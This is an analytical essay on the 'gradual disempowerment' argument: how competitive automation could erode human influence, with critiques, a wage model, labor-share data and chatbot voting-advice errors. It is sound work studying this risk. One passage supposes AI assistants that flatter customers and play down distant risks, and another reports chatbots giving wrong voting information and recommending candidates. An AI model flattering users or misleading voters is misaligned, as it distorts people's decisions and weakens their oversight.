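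Critch then changes the details so that software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competition removes whoever is slower. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people take the lead and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. It may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Similarly, fixing or closing one company would achieve little unless the competitive pressure on all of them fell.

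The early steps of this story are more believable than the last one. Firms already automate to keep up with their rivals. But factories could use up the drinking water only if landowners and lawmakers let them.

### Would owners, voters and honest assistants prevent it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, argues that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems did earn wages, they would be so easy to copy that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. The heads of a few governments and companies would also keep their formal powers. According to the notes, power would therefore probably become concentrated among some people. Their rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either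 extreme concentration or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who owns very little. Most people could lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it. Owning assets is also less secure than it sounds. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who were rich at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to factory owners. Suppose a family's fortune grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After twenty years the family is 80% richer, but its share of the economy is about a twentieth of what it was. The family could avoid this by buying shares in the growing companies, if those companies sell shares to the public.

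Legal control by voters has limits too. *the many paths to permanent disempowerment* points out that even today, a majority of citizens can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off, because courts and procedures protect its owner. Critics could fairly conclude that this lack of control isn't new and that AI hasn't clearly made it worse. But if voters never had this control, their legal rights are also a weaker safeguard than the objection assumes.

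A further objection is that honest AI assistants would warn people and speak up for them. An assistant might tell a shopkeeper that automating the tills will pay off this year, but that if every shop does the same, fewer people in town will have wages to spend. The shopkeeper can believe both statements and still automate, since holding out alone wouldn't protect those wages. The warning helps only if the shopkeepers can reach and enforce an agreement. AI may be good at arranging such agreements, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates to represent people's interests. According to the critical notes, only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so the most important deals would involve few parties.

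Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to lose power even if every AI is loyal to its user, because people will keep voluntarily handing decisions over to AI. A counterargument in the notes is that this could be good, since people are often selfish and badly informed, and a well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they could get for themselves. That is reasonable for decisions people can reverse later, but handing over irreversible ones is a much bigger gamble.

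People may also choose assistants that tell them what they like to hear. The notes describe a world with about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of firms that adapt their models for customers. In this world, most customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, while a shrinking minority buys truthful ones. This is the most convincing version of the scenario where everyone loses, but it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years. According to the notes, this is doubtful because millions of AI systems could be working on the fault.

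Humans can lose influence even when a person is still operating the AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams cost less, they will win the business even if what they produce fits human values less well.

### Why rising wages don't settle it

Earlier machines took over many tasks, and wages rose over the long run because people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues accept this history but expect AI to end the pattern. Their chart, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, shows wages climbing as automation advances and then collapsing before it is complete.

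The same pattern appears in a small example. Suppose a country has 100 workers, and machines that can do as much work as another 900 people. Every product requires a fixed mix of tasks, and machines can do only those that have been automated. Employers compete for whatever is scarce.

| Tasks automated | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 |
| 80% | 500 | 5 |
| Just under 90% | Almost 1,000 | Almost 10 |
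| 95% | 1,000 | 1 |

At first, the number of workers limits output. Each newly automated task frees workers for the remaining ones, so output and wages rise together while some machines stand idle. Once 95% of tasks are automated, employers need only 50 of the 100 workers for the tasks that machines can't do. The other 50 have to compete with machines, which pulls everyone's wage down to what it costs to have a machine do the same work. Workers then receive a tenth of the country's income.

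The real economy would not change so abruptly, because workers have different skills and firms can change their mix of tasks. People might also keep paying extra for human nurses, teachers or musicians, and then the share of automated tasks would never get that high. But the example shows that two centuries of rising wages fit both views, so we can't use them to decide which is right.

### What the figures show so far

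American workers' share of income is at a record low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. This year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports that a separate official measure also hit a record low, of 52.8%, in the second quarter. Official measures differ in which parts of the economy they cover and how they treat self-employed people's income.

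Workers' pay can rise even as their share of total income falls. If total income grows by 4% and pay by 3%, for example, a 50% share falls to 49.5%. Profits have recently been growing much faster than pay.

The fall also began long before AI could do office work. Kulveit and colleagues describe labor's share of income as stable at around 60% for over a century. But *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that it held steady at about 63% only until the end of the twentieth century. It has been falling since the early 2000s, and after the pandemic it was 1.6 percentage points below its previous level. The Boston Fed's *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains* gives economists' explanations for the longer decline, including automation, competition from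 China, workers' weaker bargaining power and companies' greater power to set prices.

Economists disagree about the latest fall in the labor share. The New York economists see little evidence of anything new. They think the fall looks much like the pattern after recessions before 2000, when the share jumped, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) compares industries and finds that technology explains some of the fall. It finds less evidence that companies simply gained more power over prices, though it leaves open the possibility that technology itself gave some companies that power. "Technology" covers much more than AI, so these findings don't show that AI has begun to displace workers.

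AI could lower workers' share without doing anyone's job. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out spending on houses and factories. A data centre employs very few people for the money it costs, so demand for labour falls. Krugman expects slower wage growth more than mass unemployment, and thinks the shift will strengthen a small class of very rich people who already dominate politics. If he is right, the political half of the chain could start before AI has replaced many workers, and labour's share would be a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output separately, along with how many major company decisions AI makes.

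Before the November 2026 elections, 21% of American adults said that they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). In a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of their answers in October about how to vote were wrong or out of date (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

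Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers. At the average error rate, a voter who asked three questions would have about a 36% chance of getting at least one bad answer, if the errors were independent.

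A wrong polling date can keep someone from voting. Companies can fix such errors, but doing so might make people more dependent on AI, because voters have little reason to check an adviser that is nearly always right. McQue also found that chatbots recommend candidates, which is more relevant to the question of who influences whom. A few companies run the most popular chatbots, so a slight political bias in one of them could reach millions of voters at once. The error rates don't show whether such a bias exists or whether it changes votes.

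### When the loss would last

People usually react to harmful changes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes things worse. One mathematical model of a self-improving AI goes further, assuming that only limited resources interfere. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the process as a flowchart from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who can't afford necessities. Strikes, new political parties, bans and boycotts could redirect the process at every step. Jedlička expects serious conflict and thinks that anticipation of very powerful AI may disrupt society before the AI exists.

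The criticism is right that the story leaves out conflict, but conflict doesn't guarantee a good result. People can resist and lose, or win in one country while its rivals carry on. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a limit on AI costs, the more companies will try to get round it, and that countries which hold back may fall behind. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

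The harm would last only if people lost both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states. Four things would have to go wrong together. AI would have to take over most of the work that gives people bargaining power, including office jobs, policing and soldiering. Ownership would have to stay narrow, so that most people lived on payments somebody else could stop. Those who gained would have to be able to block changes to the rules, and competition between countries would have to put any government that tried to change them at a disadvantage. If any one of these didn't happen, people would still have something to bargain with. For example, if a country's AI companies were broadly owned, its public could lose nearly all its wages and still be powerful.

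A slow process at least gives people time to test whether they can reverse it. One sign that they can would be a government restricting a profitable use of AI after an election fought over it, and keeping the restriction despite the companies' objections. Another would be labour's share of income recovering late in the current expansion, as it did before 2000. If the share kept falling through years of low unemployment, the business cycle would look like a much weaker explanation for the decline.

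Public bodies could most directly test their dependence on AI by working without it. A tax office could switch off its AI for a week each year and see whether its staff can still assess returns, hear appeals and send out refunds. If they can't, the office can still retrain them, as long as somebody there remembers how to do the work.
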